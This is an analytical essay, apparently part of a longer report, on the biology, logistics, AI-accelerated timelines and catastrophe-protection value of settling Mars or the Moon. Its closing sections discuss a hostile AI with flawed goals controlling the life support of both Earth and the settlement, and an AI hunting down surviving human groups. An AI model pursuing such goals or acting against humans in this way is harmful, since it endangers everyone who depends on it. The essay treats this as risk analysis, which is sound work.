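Settlers might fare worse than astronauts have. In Next Big Idea Club's *Answers to Every Question You’ve Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, Kelly and Zach Weinersmith point out that astronauts have mostly been male, middle-aged and exceptionally fit, and that few have stayed in space for more than six months.

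### Mice at partial gravity

The Moon has one-sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars has 38%, and we don't know whether either is enough to keep a body healthy. The best evidence comes from mice on the Space Station, kept in a centrifuge that presses them against the floor of their cages with a chosen force. For *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026) kept 24 male mice in orbit for four weeks at zero, 33%, 67% or 100% of Earth's gravity.

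At 33% of Earth's gravity, a little less than on Mars, the fibres of one calf muscle in the mice stayed close to their normal thickness. But the muscle as a whole still lost weight, some of its fibres changed type, and the mice's front paws gripped more weakly. At 67%, the mice had no significant problems of these kinds. An earlier paper by the same group, *Lunar gravity prevents skeletal muscle atrophy but not myofiber type shift*, found that a month at lunar gravity preserved the muscle's mass but not its mix of fibres.

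Each group had only five or six mice. The group at 33% of Earth's gravity also spent 29 hours weightless after its centrifuge stopped, about three times as long as the groups at higher gravity, so Mars may be slightly better for muscles than the result suggests. The mice were all adult males and the experiment lasted a month, so it provides little evidence about lifelong effects and none about pregnancy or growth.

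### Radiation

Earth's magnetic field and thick air block most cosmic rays. The table gives typical doses elsewhere, measured in millisieverts, a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to the body. NASA's Curiosity rover measured the dose on Mars and on the way there, and China's Chang'e-4 lander measured it on the Moon.

| Place, without extra shielding | Dose per day | Time to reach NASA's career limit of 600 |
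|---|---|---|
| Earth, natural background | 0.007 | About 250 years |
| Surface of Mars | 0.67 | 2.5 years |
| Surface of the Moon | 1.4 | 1.2 years |
| Flight to Mars | 1.8 | 11 months |

Cosmic radiation is best known for raising the risk of cancer, but it may also damage the heart. In *Multiple simulated spaceflight stressors impact cardiac fibrosis, calcium dynamics, immune function* (2026), rats that received 0.75 grays of simulated cosmic rays had scarring around the heart's blood vessels about a year later. A person in the open on Mars would absorb that much in roughly ten years. A dose spread over years usually does less harm than the same dose received quickly, so the danger to people may be smaller than the rat results suggest.

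Radiation doses must be much lower during pregnancy. US rules limit a pregnant radiation worker to 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy. Nine months in the open would expose her to about 180 millisieverts on Mars and 370 on the Moon, or 36 and 74 times the limit. A few metres of soil overhead would solve most of this problem. Families would have to live mainly underground, which would take a lot of digging but no new science. Low gravity is a harder problem because living underground doesn't change it.

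### From sperm to grandchildren

No mammal has gone from conception to adulthood in space (Ruden and Rappolee, 2024, *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis*). Researchers have tested separate stages of development, nearly always in weightlessness.

In 1979 a Soviet satellite carried two male and five female rats for 18.5 days, and a barrier separating the males from the females opened during the flight. Two of the females later showed signs of early pregnancy, but none gave birth. *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space* reports that the rats in the matching experiment on Earth didn't become pregnant, so something other than spaceflight may have been the cause. The females from the flight later had normal litters with other males. Natural mating remains hard to study because mice in orbit "get sick all the time", Ruden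 told National Geographic (*Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?*, 2026).

Researchers have therefore launched embryos. In an early attempt on the Space Shuttle, described in *Oxidative Stress as Cause, Consequence, or Biomarker of Altered Female Reproduction*, mouse embryos spent four days in orbit, and none showed any sign of further development after landing. Two later experiments, both reviewed by Ruden and Rappolee, did better:

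- In 2016 a Chinese team launched 3,400 fresh two-cell mouse embryos. Some became blastocysts, the hollow balls of about a hundred cells that normally implant in the womb. But fewer did so than on Earth, and their DNA was damaged.
- A Japanese team later sent 720 frozen embryos to the Space Station. Astronauts thawed them and grew half in weightlessness and half in a centrifuge at Earth's gravity. Fewer survived than on Earth, but the blastocysts that formed were of similar quality.

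The Chinese team's explanation for the damage, radiation, is doubtful because the Japanese embryos received about ten times the dose without similar damage. Launch vibration is another possible cause, since fresh embryos were exposed to it while frozen ones were probably protected. In the Japanese experiment, bacteria and leftover antifreeze in the culture devices probably killed many embryos. According to *Can humans reproduce in space?*, the team still has to find out whether such blastocysts would grow into live mice if transferred to mothers.

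New samples may help settle this. Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026) reports that a Chinese team grew mouse embryos on the station and brought them back in May 2026. The team was still preparing to analyse them in June.

Human cells have also fared worse in orbit. Shi (2026) reports in *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space* that researchers turned human stem cells into the precursors of eggs and sperm aboard Chinese cargo spacecraft. The success rate was about half that on Earth, and early sperm-producing cells multiplied over 25% more slowly.

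Two experiments on Earth suggest that weightlessness could impair reproduction. Both simulated it with rotating devices that keep changing which way is down. National Geographic describes one in which 30–50% fewer sperm got through a small maze built to resemble the female reproductive tract, though adding the hormone progesterone helped. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* describes the other, in which 16% of transferred mouse blastocysts (early embryos) led to live births, compared with 37% normally. Rotation also stresses embryos in ways that real weightlessness doesn't, so these figures may overstate the harm.

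### Offspring of animals that flew

Male fertility has held up fairly well after spaceflight. Male mice that spent 35 days on the Space Station had normal sperm and fathered healthy pups after returning to Earth. However, *Human development and reproduction in space* describes a later study that found altered activity in 24 genes in the livers of pups of male mice that had flown in space.

Females are more of a concern. *Female reproductive dysfunction and transgenerational consequences following prolonged spaceflight exposure* (Hong, Dalouchi and colleagues, 2026) reports on female mice that spent 42 days on the station and were mated five days after landing. They were only slightly less fertile than mice that had stayed on Earth. But their daughters ran out of eggs early and had fewer litters, and their granddaughters also had smaller egg reserves.

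The pups never flew, which makes the result in some ways more surprising, though Zimmerman's *New research on ISS shows weightlessness causes significant harm to mice babies* wrongly describes them as conceived and born in orbit. The abstract compares them only with mice on the ground, so the cause could be weightlessness, radiation or the stress of the journey. A much shorter Chinese flight had a better outcome. Universe Today's *Space Mice Come Home and Start Families* reports that one mouse gave birth to nine pups less than four weeks after landing in November 2025, and that six survived, which researchers consider normal.

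The table follows the whole cycle.

| Step | What mammals have done in space |
|---|---|
| Mating and fertilisation | Rats showed possible signs of pregnancy in 1979; nothing confirmed |
| Two-cell embryo to blastocyst | Mouse embryos completed this in weightlessness |
| Implantation in the womb | Not shown |
| Middle of pregnancy | Pregnant rats flew for 9 or 11 days, then had normal litters on Earth |
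| Birth | Never |
| Growing from newborn to adult | Never |
| Having healthy young that also grow up in space | Never |

Nobody has tried a mammalian pregnancy at lunar or Martian gravity. Researchers could test this with mice in an orbiting centrifuge. Mice are pregnant for about three weeks and can breed at about seven weeks old, so two generations could grow up in about five months. Good results would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that children could grow up healthy. A mouse's skeleton carries a few dozen grams and finishes most of its growth within months, while a child's bones, heart and balance would have to develop in low gravity for nearly twenty years.

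### The case for waiting

Kelly Weinersmith, a behavioural ecologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that nobody knows whether children born off-world could grow up to have children of their own. They make this central to the book and point out that the existing animal experiments are short and unsystematic. According to Publishers Weekly, they see "no urgent need to settle space" and think the obstacles will probably take centuries to overcome. They advise doing the research first and then sending a large population.

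Their argument is partly ethical. A baby can't accept a risk the way an adult can, and the first children on Mars would in effect be test subjects. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* (2026) argues for assisted reproduction, which could bypass some of the problems with sex and fertilisation but would not by itself make low gravity safe for a growing child.

Advocates of settlement have replied in different ways. Quillette's *Why We Should Settle Mars* (2023) argues that settling Mars would help prevent war, but this is not evidence that children would thrive there. Space Settlement Progress' *Progress on mammalian reproduction in microgravity* (2023) welcomes the Japanese embryo experiment as a step towards finding the "gravity prescription", the amount of gravity people need to reproduce, but accepts that it does not yet show that people can reproduce safely in space.

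The reply that best addresses the problem of gravity comes from the National Space Society, whose reviewer hopes the book will inspire engineers to show how to build mile-sized structures in space. Like O'Neill's habitats, a structure that large could spin to give its residents full gravity, with a radius of

radius in metres = 895 ÷ (turns per minute)<sup>2</sup>

A habitat that spins too fast makes people dizzy when they turn their heads. At one turn a minute, which nearly everyone should tolerate, the habitat would be 1.8 kilometres across, and at two turns a minute, about 450 metres.

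A habitat that rotates to simulate Earth's gravity would remove the greatest biological unknown but require far more construction. In 1975, a NASA summer study designed a ring-shaped habitat for 10,000 people with about ten million tonnes of radiation shielding. That is 1,000 tonnes per resident, compared with the 30 tonnes of equipment per resident that Turyshev allows. Most of the shielding would be unprocessed lunar soil, but builders would still have to launch it from the Moon.

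A settlement on Mars could instead build a spinning ring for pregnant women and children. Martian gravity would supply part of the load, so a ring turning three times a minute would need a radius of about 92 metres to give full Earth gravity, and its rim would move at about 104 kilometres an hour. If two-thirds of Earth's gravity is enough, as it was for the muscles of Tsuji's mice, the radius could be about 55 metres. Either ring would be much easier to build than a city in orbit, but children might have to spend most of their early lives in it.

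### A million people takes ships or centuries

Even if births in the settlement are perfectly safe, population growth is slow. At 3% a year, a population doubles about every 23 years, so a thousand people would need ten doublings, or about 230 years, to become a million. Even at its fastest, in the 1960s, the world's population grew at just over 2% a year. If mothers are 28 on average when they give birth, 3% growth requires nearly five surviving children per woman. The Amish population in North America grows slightly faster than 3% a year, so this rate is possible, but about 40% of the settlement's residents would be under 15 and unable to do much skilled work.

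The table shows how long a settlement of 1,000 would take to reach a million, if immigrants had as many children as everyone else.

| Natural increase per year | No immigration | 1,000 immigrants a year | 10,000 immigrants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 690 years | 240 years | 69 years |
| 3% | 230 years | 113 years | 46 years |

A city can therefore reach a million people within a lifetime only if most of them, or their parents, come from Earth. Sending 10,000 people a year to Mars would take about 217 ships in every launch window if each carried 100. The fast case for the 2030s allowed only about 90 ships per window, all carrying cargo.

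### How few people are enough?

A refuge, meaning a place where some people could survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild, doesn't need a million residents. It needs enough to keep having healthy children. In a small population, some genetic variants disappear by chance in each generation, and eventually everyone is closely related. The share of the original variation that remains after *t* generations is

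share remaining = (1 − 1 ÷ (2*N*<sub>e</sub>))<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, which is usually well below the headcount because some people have no children and others have many. With an effective size of 50, a settlement keeps 90% of its genetic variation after ten generations, or about 280 years, but only 37% after a hundred generations. With an effective size of 500, it keeps 90% after a hundred generations.

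Conservation biologists have long used effective population sizes of 50 and 500 as rough minimums for the short and long term, and some now recommend doubling both. If a settlement's effective size is a third of its headcount, it would need at least 1,500 to 3,000 people in the long term.

Studies of starship crews, which would be just as isolated, give a wider range. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 people could be enough if rules on who had children with whom kept inbreeding low. The anthropologist John Moore suggested about 160 for a voyage of 200 years. Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, concluded in 2014 that a safe number was 40,000. The low figures depend on planning families carefully for generations, and one fire or epidemic could ruin the plan. Smith's figure leaves a wide margin for such accidents. A few thousand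 people is a reasonable target for a refuge with good records and medical care.

Stored sperm, eggs or embryos could lower the genetic minimum much further. If a settlement of 100 people brought 10,000 samples of frozen sperm from unrelated donors and used five for each birth, it would have enough for 2,000 births, or about 20 generations at a constant population. None of the children would need to have closely related parents. The samples would weigh only a few kilograms, not counting the freezer. Some polar craters on the Moon are naturally colder than the liquid nitrogen used to store sperm.

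Storage is also the part of reproduction that has worked best in space. Science News' *Mouse sperm thrived despite six years of exposure to space radiation* reports that freeze-dried sperm from 12 mice produced about 240 healthy pups after its return to Earth. *Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells* (2025) reports offspring from sperm-producing stem cells that spent six months frozen on the station. Frozen cells can't repair radiation damage, so a settlement would have to bury its store deep underground. Earth's magnetic field also protects the station in its low orbit, which makes it a gentler test than the Moon or Mars.

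Embryos still need a womb, and no artificial one has carried a mammal from conception to birth. So a settlement of a hundred people with an excellent sperm bank could avoid inbreeding but still die out if too few women were able or willing to have children. It would also have too few people to run much industry unless machines did nearly all the work.

A refuge of a few thousand people only has to maintain its population, which takes just over two children per woman. Many rich countries have fertility rates well below that. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 27% smaller than the last, and a settlement of 5,000 would fall below 1,000 in about 145 years.

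## Which delays would remain however capable the AI?

A child born on Mars would take about twenty years to grow up, and no AI could shorten that. A good enough engineer, though, could redesign a bad pump in minutes. Most of the delays between today's rockets and a self-sufficient settlement fall somewhere between these two, so the timeline depends on how much of each delay more thinking could remove.

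### Where more intelligence stops helping

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the "marginal returns" to intelligence (the gain from adding a little more) fall when something else is scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws), and physics.

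Suppose engineers spend a year designing a machine and another year testing it. An AI that designs 100 times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to just over 12. Making the AI another 100 times faster saves less than four days.

Amodei thinks limits like these need not make progress slow, because intelligence can also find ways around them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals. He also thinks many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some of the delays facing a settlement may likewise end once an AI has the right idea.

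The history of computing is a reason for caution. The economist Charles Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), notes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. That growth rate is an average over everything people buy, though, and a single engineering project could speed up much more.

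AI research itself may run into slow steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. But it finds no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold back AI progress, and it predicts that fields such as biology would depend more than AI research on slow feedback from the real world.

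Epoch AI proposes taking one technology and estimating how long a clearly specified AI would need to develop it, which is a good way to make these general arguments concrete. It defends such estimates with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, arguing that if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

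Smarter AIs might overcome delays that expert-level AIs can't, but a delay set by nature would hold up any mind.

### Four kinds of delay

AI can remove delays caused by a shortage of thinking or labour, such as those in design, programming, planning and, with good enough robots, assembly. *Mars Seed* (2026), a design for a Martian factory that uses microbes to make materials, allows about 90 Martian days for robots to set everything up, so even instant assembly would save only about three months.

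Money and extra machines can shorten delays that come from doing too little at once. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people would take 12.9 years to build up from 3,000 to 30,000 tonnes of equipment if it gained 3,000 tonnes a year while some of the old equipment wore out. By the same formula, gaining 6,000 tonnes a year would cut that to 5.3 years, but at 1,000 tonnes a year the settlement would never reach 30,000 tonnes. The settlement would also need about 157,000 tonnes of soil overhead to protect it from radiation. Moving that soil at 100 tonnes a day would take 4.3 years, and ten times as many digging machines could do it in five months.

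Engineers can remove other delays only by choosing a different design. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an AI on Earth couldn't catch a falling tool there. Nothing can speed up the signal, but an AI running on Mars wouldn't have to wait for it.

The remaining delays are fixed by nature. The table tests the likeliest candidates.

| Delay | Would simulation help? | Would accelerated tests help? | Could a redesign avoid it? |
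|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months between launch windows to Mars | Finds some faults before launch | Only for parts testable on Earth | Yes, by choosing the Moon; much faster ships would help |
| Signal delay | No | No | Yes, with AI on site |
| Concrete hardening | Predicts its strength | Heat makes it harden faster | Yes, with metal or melted soil |
| Tuning a new chip factory | Saves some trial runs | Many trials can run at once | Partly, with simpler chips |
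| Crops ripening | Very little | Extra light helps some crops | Partly, with stored food or edible microbes |
| Pregnancy and growing up | Very little | Only in short-lived animals | No, though full gravity removes one worry |
| Faults that appear with age | Only if someone suspects them | For many parts, but not for ecosystems | Partly, by replacing parts early |

### The delays that are hardest to avoid

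Crews can leave for Mars only during launch windows, so finishing preparations faster helps only if it lets them leave in an earlier window. Turyshev assumes that robots fly to Mars first and prove that the site works, and that a crew leaves in a later window. With a 259-day flight and half a year of tests, the crew arrives 2.9 years after the robots leave Earth. With 687 days of tests, it arrives after 5.0 years. Any test shorter than about 17 months fits before the next window. Cutting the tests from 18 months to 17 could therefore bring the crew more than two years sooner, but cutting them further, even to one day, would make no difference to when it arrives.

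Industrial processes impose much shorter delays. Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow assumes that AI eliminates paperwork and matches the fastest construction on record. He still leaves time for concrete and furnace linings to cure, for catalysts to stabilize, and for new chip factories to reduce defects. He thinks AI could cut the time to make a batch of advanced chips from 90 days to 30. He expects farming to speed up by only a fifth, and medicines grown in living cells to still take 30 to 60 days.

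These delays add up when each step depends on the one before. If a chip factory needed ten rounds of correction, each requiring a finished batch, tuning it would take two and a half years at 90 days a batch, or ten months at 30. Testing hundreds of recipes in each batch could reduce the number of rounds. The settlement could also use imported chips in the meantime, as long as ships kept arriving.

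*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* gives Binder's figures for some physical limits. Refining copper or nickel with electricity takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning, which on most of the Moon would be two weeks later. All of these limits would slow each doubling of industry, but none would add decades.

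Growing up takes many years, and its stages have to happen in order. Studying a thousand pregnancies instead of ten would provide better evidence, but it wouldn't provide it sooner. Doctors could learn some things before the children were adults, by measuring their bones within months of birth and their hormones at puberty. But they couldn't know whether women who grew up on Mars could have healthy children until some of them did.

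Ageing equipment is easier to deal with, but doing so slows growth. If a hidden fault takes 20 years to develop, replacing every part after five years avoids it, even if nobody knows about the fault. But that means replacing a fifth of the equipment each year. Under the harshest conditions considered earlier for industry away from Earth, where 10% of equipment wears out each year and the total doubles every five years, this would stretch the doubling time to about 18 years. Early replacement also wouldn't help with residents' health, where slow effects would still take decades to appear.

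### Permission and politics

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't forbid settlements, but it bars countries from claiming territory in space. It also makes each government responsible for its companies' activities there, so a company needs its government's approval and continuing supervision. AI could write the application in a minute, but officials would still have to decide whether to approve it.

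The treaty also requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes guidelines that limit the microbes a Mars lander may carry, with the strictest rules where life from Earth might be able to grow. This conflicts with what settlers want. *Mars Seed* needs a site with ice just below the surface and would melt the ice into a pool, but biologists would like to look for Martian life in the same sort of place. Turyshev thinks robots should investigate such sites before people alter them irreversibly. Better robots would speed up the search, but no search could completely rule out life, so someone would have to decide when to stop looking. The guidelines aren't binding law, and they are much less restrictive for the Moon.

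US federal rules generally allow studies that expose children to substantial risk only if the children could benefit directly, or after a special national review. A planned trial of pregnancy in Martian gravity would be hard to justify under that standard. But the rules apply only to research, so a couple could conceive on Mars without a review board's approval. The law might therefore delay careful studies longer than it delays the first birth, even though the studies should come first.

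In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so they also ask how institutions could test drugs faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that safety concerns can slow the adoption of AI by decades in some fields.

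Political support can shorten delays, and losing it can end a programme even when the technology works. Moderna's Covid vaccine went from its first volunteer to US authorisation in about nine months in 2020 because governments badly wanted it. The Apollo programme ended after six landings even though its rockets worked, and nobody returned to the Moon's surface in the following half-century. For a settlement, losing political support is probably a greater danger than slow paperwork. A two-year dispute might mean missing one launch window, whereas cancelling the programme could delay the settlement by a generation.

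### A schedule in three cases

The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it sets the earliest possible finish. The estimate here assumes a city of 10,000 people on Mars with 30 tonnes of equipment per person, or 300,000 tonnes in total. The table shows years from the arrival of AGI.

| Milestone | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do nearly all physical work | 1 | 5 | 15 |
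| Cargo fleet is ready | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| First crew arrives at a tested site | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Industry reaches 300,000 tonnes | 8 | 22 | 61 |
| **Settlement can make everything it needs** | **10** | **27** | **76** |
| First children are born | 8 | 15 | 34 |
| **People born on Mars have children** | **33** | **40** | **59** |

The robot dates are guesses that cover much of the disagreement between Binder and Lee, though Lee would consider even the slow case optimistic. From the fastest case to the slowest, the fleets land an average of 75,000, 4,300 or 250 tonnes a year, as in the earlier estimates for the 2030s, and local industry doubles every 1.2, 2.8 or 5 years. The first crew's dates follow Turyshev's two timetables, with two more missed launch windows in the slow case. Replacing the last imports, such as chips and medicines, takes a further 2, 5 or 15 years. The first births come 4,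 5 or 10 years after the first crew, and the first children become parents at 25.

Several steps overlap. Robots can test the site while factories on Earth build the fleet, and children can grow up while industry expands. Full-scale industry has to wait for both the fleet and the site tests. The fleet is ready last in the fast case, and the tests finish last in the other two.

The schedule leaves out political delays, most accidents, and passenger flights. Moving 10,000 people would take about 20 years of launches in the slow case, so most of the residents would have to be born on Mars.

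In the fast and middle cases, the settlement reaches industrial independence before the first Mars-born people become parents. Going from the middle case to the fast one brings industrial independence forward by 17 years, but the first Mars-born parents by only seven. In the fast case, the city might well be able to survive without Earth in year 10, but nobody would know for another two decades whether its population could sustain itself through births. In the slow case, industrial independence comes last, so faster machines would make the whole settlement self-sufficient sooner.

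We can see which input matters most for industrial independence by changing one input at a time and keeping the rest of the middle case the same.

| Input changed | Finish with the fast value | Finish with the slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes landed per year | Year 18 | Year 38 |
| Arrival of capable robots | Year 23 | Year 37 |
| Time to replace the last imports | Year 24 | Year 37 |
| Doubling time of local industry | Year 21 | Year 32 |
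| Site tests and missed windows | Year 25 | Year 31 |

Shipping makes the biggest difference because 300,000 tonnes is small enough for a large fleet to deliver much of it. For a city with 10 million tonnes of equipment, the doubling time would matter more. The time to replace the last imports is the least certain input, because nobody has a complete list of what a settlement would have to make.

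### Molecular factories

Some people expect AI to skip most of this path by inventing far better machines. The Oxford Martin School presents the case for atomically precise manufacturing, which would make products by controlling individual atoms. It compares the idea to spaceflight in the early 20th century, when physicists had shown that rockets could reach space but nobody had built one that did. Forethought adds that smaller machines can work faster, partly because they have more surface relative to their mass and can take in material more quickly.

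If such machines could make anything from local materials, a tiny seed could replace the cargo fleet, and chips might be no harder to make than bricks. Binder doesn't rule out solar power systems of this kind doubling in several days. But the machines would still need energy, and he expects doubling to take weeks if the systems have to store power overnight or send it long distances. Many proposed designs are also made largely of carbon, which the Moon mostly lacks.

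The case assumes that general-purpose molecular factories are possible and that AI could develop them quickly. Living cells copy themselves, but they can't build a rocket engine or a water pump. If molecular factories arrived soon after AGI and eliminated the time needed for the fleet, the growth of industry and the last imports, the fast case would reach industrial independence in about year 4, when the first crew landed. The first Mars-born parents would still not appear until year 33.

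### Settlers without bodies

A settlement of machines would avoid that wait. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025) suggests sending conscious robots, our "mind children", which wouldn't need air or food and could back up their knowledge. It also recommends human outposts, because conscious robots may take longer than expected to develop and astronauts inspire young engineers.

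A settlement whose residents ran on computer chips would need no farms, nurseries or spinning rings, but it would still have to make its own robots and power plants, and it would depend even more on modern chips. In the schedule, it would avoid waiting for children to grow up but would still take 10, 27 or 76 years to become independent, or perhaps a little less because it would need no farms.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that off-world industry that AI can maintain and extend is roughly 50 to 200 years away. It describes this range as heuristic, not based on a detailed schedule, so the range is only weak evidence against a faster timeline.

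Whether machines would count as human survival depends partly on whether they are conscious. Unconscious machines could preserve our libraries, but nobody would be left to read them. Conscious AIs might have lives worth living and carry on much of what people value. Someone who cares about minds in general could then say that humanity's prospects had survived, but all humans would still be dead, which is an existential catastrophe by the definition used here.

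Digital copies of particular people have a stronger claim. Making one would require scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which nobody has come close to doing. Philosophers disagree about whether a conscious copy with all of a person's memories would be that person or someone new. A city of such copies could continue human culture and perhaps human lives, but it wouldn't continue the human species.

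Machines could also keep frozen embryos and raise people later, which would clearly count as human survival if it worked. This would require an artificial womb and robots able to bring up children without human parents. The first children would still take about twenty years to grow up.

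## Which catastrophes would a settlement survive, and would it be ready in time?

Even a Mars settlement that could already live without Earth would save humanity only from catastrophes that it survived and Earth didn't. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will live through it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. A refuge therefore doesn't help in "underkill" disasters, where enough people survive elsewhere to recover anyway, or in "overkill" disasters, which destroy the refuge too.

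Beckstead was writing about refuges on Earth. A settlement on Mars would be out of range of some disasters that would destroy any bunker on Earth, but how much this helps depends on the catastrophe. The table assumes a settlement that passes the stopped-deliveries test.

| Catastrophe | Would it reach Mars? | Could the settlement live on alone? | Could it help resettle Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | No | Yes | Yes, once the sky clears |
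| Supervolcano | No | Yes | Yes, but Earth's survivors probably wouldn't need it |
| Nuclear war | Only if someone attacks it | Yes, if nobody does | Yes, with the same doubt |
| Engineered pandemic | Possibly, aboard a ship | Yes, if it keeps the disease out | Only when the disease is gone or treatable |
| Hostile AI | Probably | Only if its own machines stay safe | Very unlikely |
| Lasting tyranny | Quite possibly | Yes, if it stays free | Hardly |

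### From asteroids to tyrants

Asteroid impacts are the clearest reason to build a settlement, but not an urgent one. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković (2019) gives the traditional estimate for an impact that would kill everyone, about one chance in 100 million a year. He puts the chance of the largest volcanic eruptions at about twice that. At these rates, about 30 such disasters would happen over the billion years that Earth should stay habitable, so Ćirković has a good argument for leaving eventually. The risk of one happening during another century of waiting is about three in a million.

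Eruptions and nuclear wars could fill the sky with ash or soot and ruin harvests for years. Beckstead doubts that this would kill everyone. Humans with stone tools survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. For all-out nuclear war, he cites a 1979 US government estimate that 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians would die within 30 days. Even if a collapse eventually left only one person in 10,000 alive, Earth would still have about 800,000 people, 80 times as many as a Martian city of 10,000.

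The Martians would have working industry, which the survivors on Earth might lack, but getting it there would be hard. A 120-tonne ship carrying 20 tonnes of people and equipment would need about 670 tonnes of propellant made on Mars, and it would have to land without a tower to catch it. Anyone who had grown up in Martian gravity would weigh 2.6 times as much on Earth.

A settlement looks more useful in a pandemic. The flight to Mars takes months, so most infections would become apparent on the way, though a slow one like HIV might not. The Moon is only three days away, so a settlement there would need a strict quarantine. But quarantine also works on Earth. Turchin and Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that American Samoa and New Caledonia had no deaths from the 1918 flu. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams conclude in a case study that China and Western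 Australia served as refuges for the first two years of Covid-19, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022).

Someone who designed a disease to kill everybody would be harder to defend against. Beckstead considers this one of only two cases where people in a refuge could plausibly be the only survivors. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radiation, which nobody is known to have made. But to kill everyone outside the refuge, the disease would have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples.

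A lasting tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe even if it kills no one. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can hold together if messages take up to three months each way and an army can arrive within six months. Mars is roughly within that range, though launch windows would complicate an invasion. A settlement could also become a tyranny on its own, since whoever controlled the air supply could threaten everyone.

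### Risks that strike both worlds

A second home protects humanity only from the part of the risk that the two homes don't share. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity on Earth, *c* is the share of that risk that would also destroy the settlement, and *f* is the chance that the settlement later fails on its own, then

risk with a settlement = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

With *p* and *f* both at 10%, a settlement that shared none of Earth's risk would cut the total from 10% to 1%. If it shared a fifth of the risk, the total would be 2.8%. If it shared four-fifths, the total would be 8.2%, which is a small improvement for such a large project.

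The share of existential risk that a settlement would remove depends on which catastrophes are likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. His estimates for individual causes are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. These are rough personal judgements, but on his numbers a settlement that survived only natural catastrophes would remove less than a thousandth of the total risk. If it also survived every nuclear war and engineered pandemic, it would remove about a fifth. AI accounts for more than half, so the value of a settlement depends mostly on whether it could survive a hostile AI.

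### An AI that is already there

A settlement built by AI would probably also depend on AI to operate. In the plans for building one quickly, an AI on Mars controls robots that do nearly all the work. If the same model runs Earth's factories and the settlement's air supply, a dangerous flaw in its goals would be present on both planets from the beginning, so cutting the radio link wouldn't protect the settlement.

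The settlers could use a different AI, which would reduce the shared risk unless its developers had made the same mistakes. They could also keep manual controls for air and water. But if they had to switch off their robots, 10,000 people would be far too few to run the settlement's industry. A settlement this dependent on robots is the kind that AI could finish soonest, but it is also the most exposed to risks from AI.

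Distance would help against less capable machines. Turchin and Green imagine an army of drones that attacks everyone because of a faulty command or a computer virus. People in remote places could wait until the drones ran out of fuel and ammunition. Turchin and Green also suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups that posed no threat would take too many resources, though it could later decide otherwise. This seems less likely to protect a Martian city than a fishing village, because the city would have rockets, chip factories and the ability to build a rival AI.

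### Thorstad's doubt and Rendall's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would bring a lasting fall in the risk of extinction. His doubt matters because many arguments for protecting the distant future assume such a fall. If the risk per century is always *r*, the number of further centuries we can expect to survive is

expected centuries = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, we could expect to survive five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that only to six, because the next century would be just as dangerous. But if the risk later fell to 1 in 10,000 per century and stayed there, we could expect nearly 10,000 centuries. The enormous number of future people in Gottlieb's moral case therefore depends on humanity getting through a short "time of perils" into a much safer era.

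Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect people from natural disasters. He doesn't think they would help much against engineered diseases or hostile AI, at least until people live around many stars, which could take thousands of years.

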